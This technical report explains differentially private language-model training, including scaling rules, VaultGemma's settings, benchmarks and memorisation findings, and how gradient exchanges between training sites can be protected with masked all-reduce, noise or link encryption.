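McKenna and colleagues used BERT models, an older kind of language model that learns by guessing words hidden in a passage. Their models had between 4.5 million and 778 million weights. They aimed to predict the loss, a measure of prediction error, for any combination of compute, data and privacy budgets. The compute budget is the number of arithmetic operations, the data budget is the number of people who each contribute one text sequence, and the privacy budget is ε.

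Training a separate model for every combination would have taken too much compute, so the researchers assumed that privacy affects learning almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. They kept the batch at 1,024 sequences and tested 18 ratios, each half the previous one, from 1/64 down to about one in 8.4 million. They also trained models without noise. A ratio of 0.0000012, for example, means a noise multiplier of 0.0012 in a batch of 1,024, which gives almost no privacy. In a batch of about 500,000, the same ratio means a multiplier of 0.6, which can be enough for ε = 2. A run that takes little compute can therefore be used to estimate the results of a private run with a far larger batch.

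They turned the measurements into a prediction in four steps.

1. They trained the models for 128,000 steps at each noise level, tried three learning rates, and recorded the average loss every 100 steps.
2. They smoothed the results so that the loss never rose with more training or fell with more noise.
3. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve L = E + A/T^α. T is the number of steps, E is the loss that the curve approaches as T grows, and A and α determine how quickly it gets there.
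4. They interpolated between the model sizes and noise levels they had tested.

Training a model with M weights for T steps, on batches of B sequences with S tokens each, takes about 6 × M × B × S × T operations. The researchers listed the combinations that fit a given compute budget and calculated how much noise each one needed for the chosen ε. They then looked up the predicted loss for each combination and picked the one with the lowest loss.

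The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best model without differential privacy. With 10²² operations, the best size was about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The private model processes much more text instead. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but for ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues usually found that the best ratio was between 1,000 and 100,000.

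A weak guarantee still has this drawback. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training.

McKenna and colleagues estimated that good settings reduce the computation needed for private training by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with poor ones. They compared their choices with three plausible configurations, each using 10¹⁹ operations and a dataset of 10 million sequences. One followed ordinary practice, with 335 million weights and batches of 1,295 sequences, and did very badly at most values of ε. The best of the three did about as well as an optimised run that used a fifth of the computation. These savings are relative to badly planned private training, so they don't mean that private training needs less computation than ordinary training.

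### When more computation stops helping

Larger batches dilute the noise, but they also raise the noise multiplier that a given ε requires. When batches are large enough, this multiplier is roughly proportional to (B/N) × √T/ε, where N is the number of sequences in the dataset. Dividing by the batch size gives

noise-batch ratio ∝ √T / (N × ε)

The batch size B has cancelled out, so enlarging the batch no longer reduces the ratio. Only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps would. The formula doesn't apply to smaller batches, because the multiplier cannot fall far below about 0.5 without weakening a guarantee such as ε = 2. At those sizes, doubling the batch nearly halves the ratio.

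McKenna and colleagues estimated how much computation is useful for different datasets. Their results for ε = 4 were:

| Sequences in the dataset | Operations at which gains level off | Best model size | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million weights | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million weights | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million weights | 1.66 |
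| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million weights | 1.23 |

With 10 million sequences, raising ε from 4 to 16 moved the limit to 2.0 × 10²¹ operations and reduced the loss to 2.15. The bottom two rows are less reliable. Both have the same best model size, 330 million weights, as do all the larger budgets in the results, so that size may reflect the range of settings the researchers searched.

The assumption about the noise-batch ratio is also approximate. At some noise levels, training with smaller batches reached a lower loss than training with larger batches at the same ratio. McKenna and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including a fault in the training software, but didn't find the cause. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave very similar results, so the discrepancy may matter less at the batch sizes a private run would use.

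Two runs with the same ε and δ can also differ in how well they resist attacks. At ε = 8, the researchers varied the batch size and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. Some settings had nearly the same predicted loss as others but made membership inference noticeably easier. A developer that chooses settings only by loss and ε could therefore end up with weaker protection than necessary.

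### One billion weights

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. Its designers refined the scaling rule with new experiments, testing seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. *VaultGemma* reports that the final loss was within 1% of their prediction. This supports the method for a model that predicts the next token, as current language models do, rather than one that fills in hidden words, as BERT does.

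| Setting | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion |
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips |

Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before each model update. This gave room for 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the expected batch. The team also kept the sequences short, at 1,024 tokens, to make such large batches practical.

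Simple arithmetic on these settings shows how much noise and computation the run involved:

noise-batch ratio = 0.614 / 517,989 ≈ 0.0000012

length of the noise = 0.0000012 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.04

tokens processed = 517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion

operations = 6 × 1 billion × 53 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²³

The noise length of 0.04 applies to the averaged gradient with a clipping limit of 1. The average can be at most 1 long, but it may be much shorter because gradients from different texts point in different directions and partly cancel out. The noise may therefore be much more than 4% of the average's length.

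The dataset contained 13 trillion tokens, so training on 53 trillion tokens took about four passes over it. This was 53,000 tokens per weight, within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. At 20 tokens per weight, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 51 billion weights on one trillion tokens.

A one-billion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a two-thousandth of VaultGemma's computation. This comparison overstates the difference from normal practice, because developers often train small models on many more than 20 tokens per weight to improve them without making them more expensive to run.

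*VaultGemma* compares its model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
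| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google's announcement describes VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma answered more quiz questions correctly than GPT-2 but fewer than a third as many as Gemma 3.

The scores don't isolate the effect of the noise. VaultGemma has the architecture and training data of the Gemma 2 family, so it differs from Gemma 3 in more than privacy. Measuring the effect exactly would require a second model with the same design, data and computation but no noise. There is also some doubt about the test conditions, because the technical report lists the HellaSwag score as obtained without worked examples, while Google's model card lists the same score with ten.

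### Facts that the model doesn't learn

A scaling rule that predicts only the loss may miss some of the harm differential privacy does to a model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned with differential privacy often had a lower perplexity than models fine-tuned without it, but wrote less accurate articles.

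They also tested VaultGemma. Each model received the title of a Wikipedia article and wrote an article with that title. Another language model then split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Wikipedia articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
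| About AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| About science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same mixture of data, although it has about twice as many weights. VaultGemma scored lower than Gemma 2 2B on all three sets. On the science set, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though the Wikipedia articles in that set were written after 2020 and so were probably in VaultGemma's training data but could not have been in GPT-2's.

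The privacy guarantee itself causes some loss of facts, because it keeps the model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one sequence. According to Google's announcement, the model can generally still learn information that appears in many sequences.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it under differential privacy. They trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the 30 facts, even those repeated 900 times in total. Starting from random weights made learning even harder. The experiment was much smaller than VaultGemma's training run, where huge batches dilute the noise, so 900 repetitions is not a threshold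 for large models.

Noise also seems to change the kinds of errors a model makes. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words. The model then has more chances to choose a wrong word, and it states false facts instead of only leaving out true ones.

### The dispute over memorised text

*VaultGemma* reports no detectable memorisation. Google's team took about one million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. The earlier Gemma models reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none. If the samples were independent, finding none in one million suggests a true rate below about 3 in a million for text chosen this way.

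In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) used passages that a model was more likely to memorise. They kept 14,460 passages from a benchmark drawn from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each appeared at least five times in the Pile, had only one continuation there and didn't simply repeat itself.

VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, or about 1,100 passages. Gemma 2 2B reproduced 10.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, reproduced 10.7%. When Diwan and colleagues made five attempts at each passage, the figures rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. On these repeated passages, differential privacy was associated with about 30% less memorisation, a much smaller difference than in Google's test.

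The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time. VaultGemma's designers say they count repeated sequences as separate privacy units. Because ε grows with the number of copies, ε = 2 for one sequence becomes ε = 10 for a passage that appears in five. The team also deliberately repeated some documents, sampling them up to seven times for the training mixture. A passage in a document sampled seven times would have ε = 14, even if the document appeared only once in the original sources.

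Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculated more precisely how much protection remains. For any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives the correct next token, their formula gives the most that a passage's presence in the training data can raise the average score. The last column below shows the result for ε = 2 and δ = 0.

| Copies of the passage | ε for the passage | Largest possible rise in the score |
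|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.996 |

These limits describe the worst case. Che and colleagues also compare training sets that contain the passage with ones where other text replaces it, while VaultGemma's guarantee is for removing a sequence. Even so, the limits show how little the guarantee rules out after a few repetitions. With five copies of a passage, it allows a model to go from almost never producing the passage to almost always producing it.

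Some of the text Diwan and colleagues tested may not have been in VaultGemma's training data. Google hasn't published the full dataset, and a passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear more or less often in Google's data. Models can also sometimes complete text they have never seen if it resembles other text. But chance can't plausibly explain every case. In one test, VaultGemma received half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 seemingly random digits and letters, and produced the other half correctly. A random guess would succeed about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

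Their second experiment is much weaker evidence. They gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts that contained common first names and asked for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. Without the training data or a comparison model, nobody can tell whether VaultGemma had memorised these details or generated plausible ones that happened to be correct. The researchers say this result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

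A developer worried about wiretapping also has to choose its privacy unit carefully. Suppose it wants to hide that it has licensed a 100,000-token book, which fills about 98 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If ε is 2 per sequence, it is 196 for the whole book, and that guarantee is far too weak to stop an eavesdropper from recognising that the developer used the book. Making the whole book the privacy unit would fix this, but the developer would have to clip the book's combined contribution and would have far fewer units in its dataset.

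### Extending the results to frontier models

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest public example of a language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first such model with one billion weights. Ramesh and colleagues still used it to study private pretraining in September 2026. Sinha, VaultGemma's first author, cited it in a 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, as proof that the method works at production scale, but the talk focused on fine-tuning. A developer could have trained a larger one without announcing it.

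The privacy calculations can be extended with confidence because they depend on the batch size, number of steps and dataset size, but not on the model. McKenna and colleagues state that the batch size beyond which larger batches stop helping is roughly proportional to N × √(ε/T), where N is the number of training sequences, ε is the privacy budget and T is the number of steps. VaultGemma's dataset would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, which gives a value of about 57 million. Its batch was less than a hundredth of that size, so more computation could probably have reduced the effect of the noise considerably.

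The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to protect the links between sites. If each of four sites added the full noise to its uploads, a run like VaultGemma's would need batches at least twice as large to compensate, which would raise its total from 3 × 10²³ operations to at least 6 × 10²³.

The loss of quality in a much larger model is harder to predict. At 20 tokens per weight, a hypothetical run with 10²⁶ operations would train an ordinary model with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. At VaultGemma's 53,000 tokens per weight, the same number of operations would train a model with about 18 billion weights on 940 trillion tokens. That would take 72 passes over a dataset of VaultGemma's size, and the best ratio of tokens to weights could be different at that scale.

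It is also unclear how strongly noise would affect a model with many more weights. At the same noise-batch ratio, a model 100 times as large receives a noise vector ten times as long. Yet in one formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted to their results, the harm from noise grows only as M^0.07, where M is the number of weights, so it would be about 38% greater for the larger model. They consider the form of this formula somewhat ad hoc, and none of their models had more than a billion weights.

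Larger models also raise an engineering problem. Each of VaultGemma's chips held a complete copy of the model, so it could calculate a sequence's gradient by itself. Frontier developers have to split a model over many chips, which must combine their parts of each sequence's gradient to find the gradient's length before clipping it. McKenna and colleagues expect clipping to add little computation in principle, but say that training across many machines needs more study, especially when developers split the model.

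A developer could pretrain on public text without noise and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on confidential documents, which would take much less compute than private pretraining. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), for example, describes private fine-tuning on at most 50 million tokens, about a millionth of what VaultGemma processed. As *VaultGemma* points out, this approach leaves all the pretraining data unprotected, so the developer would first have to remove anything sensitive from it.

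Fine-tuning with noise may also teach the model little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI topics that it hadn't seen before. Without differential privacy, the share of supported claims about those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. It rose only to 33.8% with ε = 16, and fell to 31.6% with ε = 8.

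## Measured systems that encrypt or add noise to sums inside the network

When sites use pairwise masks, anyone who records every message can add the messages up and get the total. Differential privacy also leaves the total readable. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) describes an all-reduce that hides both the separate updates and their total from the network. It is designed for supercomputers, where some network switches can do the addition.

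### Why switches can't add ordinary ciphertext

A switch that can add vectors receives one from each computer and sends the sum back to all of them. Each computer then sends its gradient only once, whereas it would send nearly twice as much data if the computers were connected in a large ring. Chrapek and colleagues also cite reductions in latency by a factor of 3 to 18. But the switch has to read the numbers to add them, so existing systems send them through the network unprotected.

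With ordinary encryption, sites can't add encrypted numbers and then decrypt the result to get the original total. A typical cipher uses the key to choose which of a number's bits to flip. Suppose one site encrypts its update with the key 13 and another uses the key 6. The updates 5 and 7 become 8 and 1, which add up to 9. The updates 6 and 6 become 11 and 0, which add up to 11. Both pairs of updates total 12, but their encrypted sums differ, so the sites can't apply one fixed correction to recover the total.

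The sites could give the switches their keys, but someone could then read the data at any switch. Because the sites don't know in advance which route the messages will take, they would have to share keys with every switch. Decrypting and re-encrypting at each switch would also take time.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting someone without the key calculate with encrypted numbers. A switch adds the encrypted updates, and the sites decrypt the result to get the true total. Most such schemes add far too much overhead for training. Paillier's well-known scheme, which supports addition, at least doubles the size of the data, which cancels the traffic saved by adding in the switch. Fully homomorphic schemes, which allow any calculation, can expand single bits by a factor of 10,000, although newer ones come close to a factor of two for long messages.

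HEAR can be much cheaper because all the sites may hold the keys. Its only outsider is the network.

### A mask that doesn't cancel

Chrapek and colleagues assume an attacker who can observe the whole network, such as a malicious system administrator. They trust no network card, switch or router, but they assume that the computers, or protected areas inside them, keep the keys secret. The attacker may also influence some of the program's input data. An eavesdropper on every link between a developer's sites sees the same traffic but usually has less influence over the input.

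In the integer version, each site generates a mask of its own. It adds this mask to its update and subtracts the next site's mask. The last site only adds its own. With the updates 5, 7 and 2 from the earlier example, and masks of 13, 6 and 21, the messages are:

| Site | Update | Masks | Message, modulo 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 13 − 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | + 6 − 21 | −8, which wraps to 24 |
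| 3 | 2 | + 21 | 23 |
| Total | 14 | + 13 | 59, which wraps to 27 |

The masks 6 and 21 cancel, but 13 remains. A switch adds the messages and sends the total, 27, to the sites. They can all generate the first site's mask, so each subtracts 13 and gets 14.

If site 3 also subtracted 13, its message would be 10 and the messages would add up to 14. All the masks would then cancel, as pair masks do, and an eavesdropper could read the total. The three messages in the table are consistent with all 32,768 possible trios of updates, each with exactly one set of masks. Pair masks would leave only the 1,024 trios with the right total.

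The extra mask also protects the second half of a ring all-reduce. With pair masks, a tap on one link of a three-site ring collects two thirds of the finished aggregate. With HEAR, the finished value on every link is still masked, as 27. A DiLoCo run could use the same method if the aggregator only added the changes and each site applied the outer optimiser to its own copy of the weights. An aggregator that calculated and returned ordinary weights would need the unmasked total.

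The sites must change the masks for every exchange. If they reused them and the true total rose from 14 to 20, the visible sum would wrap to 1. An eavesdropper could subtract the earlier visible sum, 27, wrap the result and learn that the total had risen by 6. HEAR therefore updates a shared secret number before each all-reduce and uses it to generate new masks. Repeating a failed exchange is also safer, because each attempt's total has a different mask and an outsider learns nothing by subtracting one from the other.

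HEAR lacks most of the protection that secure aggregation gives participants against each other. In the example, site 2 needs the masks 6 and 21 to prepare its message and 13 to decrypt the total. If it intercepts site 1's message, it can calculate site 1's update as 12 − 13 + 6 = 5. This would be unacceptable to competing hospitals, but it hardly matters to a developer that already trusts all its sites.

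An attacker who can change messages can alter the total without being detected by the basic scheme. For example, adding 3 to any message in the table adds 3 to the decrypted total. Chrapek and colleagues describe authentication tags that a switch can add up along with the data, but these could increase traffic by more than 200%. Link encryption that detects altered messages needs only a short tag for each packet.

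### Floating-point numbers

Training software usually represents gradients as floating-point numbers, which store a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. HEAR's integer masks don't work on these directly, because floating-point addition rounds its results, so adding a large mask would lose the digits of a small update.

For floating-point sums, HEAR multiplies each update by a secret factor instead. Suppose three sites have the updates 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and share the secret factor 3. They send 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, which add up to 1.35, and dividing by 3 gives the correct total of 0.45. Every site must use the same factor for a given entry, or division won't recover the total.

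Because of that shared factor, an eavesdropper who intercepts all three messages can tell that the updates are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and whether they have the same sign. If they knew one update, they could calculate the factor and then the other two. Each entry of the vector has a different factor, so the damage would be limited to that entry. Chrapek and colleagues accept that the method doesn't hide when different sites have equal values.

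Their security claims differ accordingly. They claim that the integer encryption remains secure even if an attacker can choose numbers and see them encrypted. For floating-point numbers, they claim security only against an attacker who sees nothing but encrypted messages, and even then multiplication doesn't produce perfectly uniform results. In a test with 32-bit numbers, an attacker's best guess at a number's significant digits was right about once in 2.8 million attempts, compared with once in 8.4 million for a random guess. This advantage is negligible, and the visible ratios seem to be a more serious weakness.

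HEAR also has to change the floating-point arithmetic, because standard hardware turns a number that is too large into infinity, which would give an attacker a fixed reference point. HEAR instead lets the exponents wrap round, as the integers do, and needs two more exponent bits to track which of two numbers is larger. A switch would need new circuits or software to add numbers in this format. The loss of precision is small if messages can grow by two bits, but the rounding error grows by slightly less than a factor of ten if they have to stay the same size.

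Another floating-point method hides the ratios. It replaces each value x with e^x, multiplies the masked results together and takes the logarithm of the product to get the sum of the original values. This loses more precision and narrows the range of usable values.

Rounding the updates to whole numbers looks more practical for a developer. Chrapek and colleagues note that their integer scheme also works for fixed-point numbers if all participants agree on a scale in advance. The scheme then keeps its stronger security, needs no new hardware and doesn't lengthen the messages, as long as the rounded values are small enough that their total doesn't overflow.

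### Measurements on a supercomputer

Chrapek and colleagues tested their software, HEAR, on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with network connections of 100 gigabits per second. They compared it with the supercomputer's own unencrypted all-reduce. For integer vectors of 16 MiB, the unencrypted version peaked at 11.1 GB per second and HEAR reached 9.5 GB per second. With up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines, HEAR consistently achieved about 80% of the unencrypted speed.

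Much of this depended on careful programming. The software achieved 67% of the unencrypted speed when it encrypted the whole vector before sending any of it. The speed rose to about 86% when the software split the vector into blocks of about 130 to 260 KB, so that the processors could encrypt one block while the network added another. For 16-byte messages, encryption and decryption added 7% to the communication time if the processor had built-in instructions for the AES cipher, and 76% if the software generated its masks with a slower method.

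The evaluation measures how much HEAR slows an ordinary all-reduce. It doesn't include a switch that adds encrypted numbers, so the combined benefit of encryption and in-network adding remains untested.

The deep-learning results come from simulations that reproduce each model's communication pattern. The simulations used 32-bit floating-point gradients, so they used the weaker form of encryption.

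| Model | Processes | Extra time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (image recognition) | 256 | 31% |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 256 | 17% |
| CosmoFlow (cosmology) | 256 | 11% |
| GPT-3 (language) | 384 | 3% |

ResNet-152 had the largest slowdown because all its communication was all-reduce, which the software encrypted. The other models also used kinds of communication that the software didn't encrypt, so GPT-3's 3% slowdown reflects encryption of only part of its traffic. This limitation matters less for a developer whose sites exchange only updates, because all the traffic on the long links could go through the encrypted all-reduce. The sites could also hide some of the delay by encrypting while the accelerators continued training.

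### Noise in place of encryption

In *DPAR*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an all-reduce with differential privacy. According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, each process adds noise to its data, the network sums the noisy vectors, and the processes use the result as it is. They don't need shared keys or decryption, and they save more time by drawing on a pool of noise.

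DPAR therefore doesn't hide the total. An eavesdropper gets the same noised numbers that the sites train on, so DPAR can't replace HEAR as a protection for the weights.

DPAR seems to be faster than HEAR. OwnYourAI reports a lead of up to 34.7% in tests that included DeepSeek language models, run on the American supercomputers Delta and Frontier. With 2,048 processes and ResNet-152, DPAR took 12.2% longer than unprotected communication and HEAR took 48.6% longer, which implies that HEAR took about 32% longer than DPAR. HEAR's designers measured a much smaller overhead of 31% with 256 processes on another machine. OwnYourAI's figures are second-hand and deserve less trust than HEAR's published measurements.

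The privacy guarantee is harder to assess, because OwnYourAI calls it strong without giving ε, δ, the privacy unit or the accuracy of the trained models. Speed alone is little evidence of privacy, since adding a tiny amount of noise takes as long as adding enough to give useful protection.

Choosing a privacy unit is also difficult when a system adds noise during communication. An all-reduce normally receives gradients that the training program has already summed, so the communication software cannot clip each example's gradient as DP-SGD requires. It could clip the whole vector, but the privacy unit would then be one process's entire contribution. Alternatively, the training program could clip each example's gradient before summing, but the developer would then need most of DP-SGD anyway, and the communication system would only supply the noise.

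According to OwnYourAI, the independent noise in DPAR's total grows with the square root of the number of processes. With 2,048 equal contributions, the total noise is about 45 times the noise from one process, while the sum can be up to 2,048 times as large as one contribution. A few sites that each add noise only once would benefit much less from this averaging.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to combine cryptography with differential privacy, tested how extra noise affects accuracy by simulating 100 participants who trained a small image classifier on handwritten characters with ε = 1. Each participant added a share of the noise, and the shares grew with the number of participants who might secretly cooperate and subtract their own shares. Accuracy stayed stable with up to 90 such participants, although the total noise had tripled by that point. With 99, every participant had to add the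 full amount, and accuracy was about 10% lower.

When four sites each add the full noise, the total only doubles, which is within the range that did little harm in this experiment. However, a small classifier may tolerate noise much better than a large language model does.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) describes a model that stays encrypted except when the participants inspect it. Each participant sends an encrypted share of noise, and the server adds the shares to the encrypted model before the participants see it. Encryption alone hides the model from wiretappers who lack the key, while the noise limits what the people who inspect the model can learn about the training data.

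### Masks for a trillion weights

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that their secure aggregation protocol would increase each user's traffic by a factor of 1.73 with 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit values per user. Sending each value in 26 bits, because the sum of 1,024 such values can need that many, accounts for a factor of about 1.63. Most of the rest is keys and secret shares, which take up roughly 0.2 MB per user regardless of the update's length. The overall factor would be much smaller for a few data centres.

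For a model with a trillion weights, an update at 2 bytes per weight is 2 TB. Holding the total from four sites takes 18 bits per value, which increases each upload by 12.5%, to 2.25 TB. If the sites round their updates so that the total fits in 16 bits, each upload stays at 2 TB. The keys add a negligible amount in either case.

Some other aggregation systems split each update between two servers. To send the value 5, a participant could send 12 to one server and 25 to the other, because 12 + 25 = 37, which wraps around to 5 if the system counts modulo 32. Neither server can read the value alone, but together they can compute the total across participants. *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) points out that traffic in existing systems like these grows with the length of the vector, which limits how long the vectors can be. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) reports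 that vectors in modern learning tasks have tens to hundreds of millions of values. An update for a trillion weights would be at least a thousand times longer.

Pair masks require more computing than traffic. In a group of four, each site needs three masks as long as the update:

3 masks × 10¹² values × 2 bytes = 6 TB

With pair masks, each site therefore has to generate 6 TB of pseudorandom data per exchange. A site using HEAR also generates 6 TB, for two masks to prepare its message and one to decrypt the total. Adding sites to the group increases the work per site with pair masks, but not with HEAR.

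A data centre can manage this work. One processor core on Piz Daint could decrypt HEAR's integer vectors, which requires generating one mask, at up to 18 GB per second. At that speed, generating 6 TB of masks would take about 330 seconds on one core, or 9 seconds if the 36 cores in one machine could divide the work perfectly. Sending a 2 TB update over a link of 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds. The energy use is also small. Chrapek and colleagues cite 275 picojoules per bit for AES, or about 13,000 joules for 6 TB, which is about what a 700-watt accelerator uses in 19 seconds.

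Link encryption also has to generate pseudorandom data for everything a site sends and receives. The table compares the approximate amounts for a 2 TB update.

| Method | Four sites | Ten sites | Who can read the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair masks | 6 TB per site | 18 TB per site | Anyone who intercepts all the uploads |
| HEAR | 6 TB per site | 6 TB per site | Sites only |
| Link encryption with a central aggregator | 4 TB per site | 4 TB per site | Sites and aggregator |
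| Link encryption in a ring | 6 TB per site | 7.2 TB per site | Sites only |

The figures for link encryption with an aggregator exclude the aggregator's work. The last site in HEAR's chain needs only 4 TB because it adds one mask instead of two.

### When encrypted adding would help

Since the overheads are similar, the choice depends mainly on who adds the updates. If the aggregator is in one of the developer's own buildings, or the sites add them in a ring, every point that reads the data is already trusted. Link encryption then hides the updates and the total from a wiretapper, works with any number format and can detect altered messages.

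HEAR has an advantage if the developer wants untrusted equipment to add the updates. Suppose four sites connect through a rented building where a switch could combine their updates. Each site would send its 2 TB once, instead of sending 3 TB in a ring. With ordinary encryption, the switch couldn't add the updates without a key, and giving it one would expose them in the rented building. HEAR would let the switch add the updates without reading them.

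The saving is smaller with fewer sites: a third for four sites, a quarter for three and nothing for two, because two sites can send each other their updates directly. The developer could also make one of its four sites the aggregator and use link encryption. The other three sites would then send and receive only 2 TB each, but the aggregator's connection would carry 6 TB in each direction. A developer with one particularly well-connected site may therefore have little reason to pay for an untrusted switch.

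Faster adding also saves a smaller share of the total time over long distances. In a supercomputer, an exchange takes only microseconds, and a switch can save a large share of that time. Between two sites 7,400 km apart, light in a fibre takes about 37 milliseconds to travel one way, and a large update then takes seconds or minutes to arrive.

HEAR fits better inside a site, where thousands of chips exchange data over short, fast connections and switches that sum the data in transit can nearly halve the traffic. Ordinary encryption is also more likely to be a bottleneck there. *CryptMPI* (2020), which presents a faster encrypted communication library, warned that data-centre networks were so fast that encryption could slow communication very significantly. A developer that already encrypts the links between its sites could still have a reason to use HEAR if it is worried about a tap inside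 a building or an administrator who can read the switches there.

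## What deployed multi-site and federated systems use on their links

Companies that run several data centres usually protect the links between them with ordinary encryption. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft extended it to internal traffic after leaked documents suggested in 2013 that intelligence agencies were tapping private cables. Secure aggregation and differential privacy are also used, but mainly in systems whose participants don't trust the server.

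### The taps on Google's and Yahoo's cables

On 30 October 2013, the *Washington Post* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013), the documents described MUSCULAR, a programme in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, intercepted data on fibre-optic cables used by Google and Yahoo. The programme yielded more than 180 million new records in 30 days, or about 70 a second, according to an Associated Press report in MPR News' *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers* (2013).

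These cables connected the companies' data centres, much as a developer's cables connect its training sites. The agencies could hardly have sorted the traffic into records if all of it had been encrypted. A private cable keeps out ordinary internet users, but it may run unwatched for hundreds of kilometres.

Google (2014) announced in March 2014 that it now encrypted every Gmail message moving between data centres. It had made this a priority after the first Snowden revelations in summer 2013, before the report about the cables. The Next Web (2014) reported that Yahoo had encrypted all traffic between its data centres by 31 March 2014.

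Microsoft made a similar promise, though it had no direct evidence that anyone had intercepted its customers' data. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Smith (2013), the company's general counsel, wrote that its main services would encrypt customer content between data centres by the end of 2014. He also promised perfect forward secrecy, in which the two ends use temporary keys and then delete them, so that a long-term key stolen later can't decrypt recorded traffic.

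Google's promise covered email, Microsoft's covered customer content, and Yahoo's covered all traffic between its data centres. A company's own training updates are neither email nor customer content, so a developer would need a rule as broad as Yahoo's, or equipment that encrypts everything on the cable.

### Encryption between data centres today

Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* states that network hardware in its Azure cloud service uses MACsec to encrypt traffic between data centres when it leaves buildings that Microsoft or its contractors control. MACsec protects Ethernet frames, the small units in which network devices send data. The device at one end of a link encrypts each frame, and the device at the other end decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to a frame, or about 2% if the frame carries 1,500 bytes.

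Google's equivalent encrypts data closer to the program that sends it. The company's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, describes two systems. Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS) lets two of Google's services confirm each other's identity and agree on a key. The PSP security protocol then encrypts the data, in the server's network card if the card supports it. Google uses PSP within and between its data centres, with a different key for each connection.

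| | MACsec between Azure data centres | PSP in Google's network |
|---|---|---|
| What encrypts the data | Network devices at the ends of each link | Servers or their network cards |
| Where the data are readable | Both servers and the network devices between links | The two servers |
| What a key covers | Traffic on one link | One connection |

The difference matters if an update passes through a router in a rented building. With MACsec, the router decrypts every frame and encrypts it again for the next cable, so someone who controls the router could read the update, whereas with PSP the router forwards data it can't read. But MACsec hides the network addresses inside each frame, which show which servers are communicating, and PSP doesn't. A developer can use both at once.

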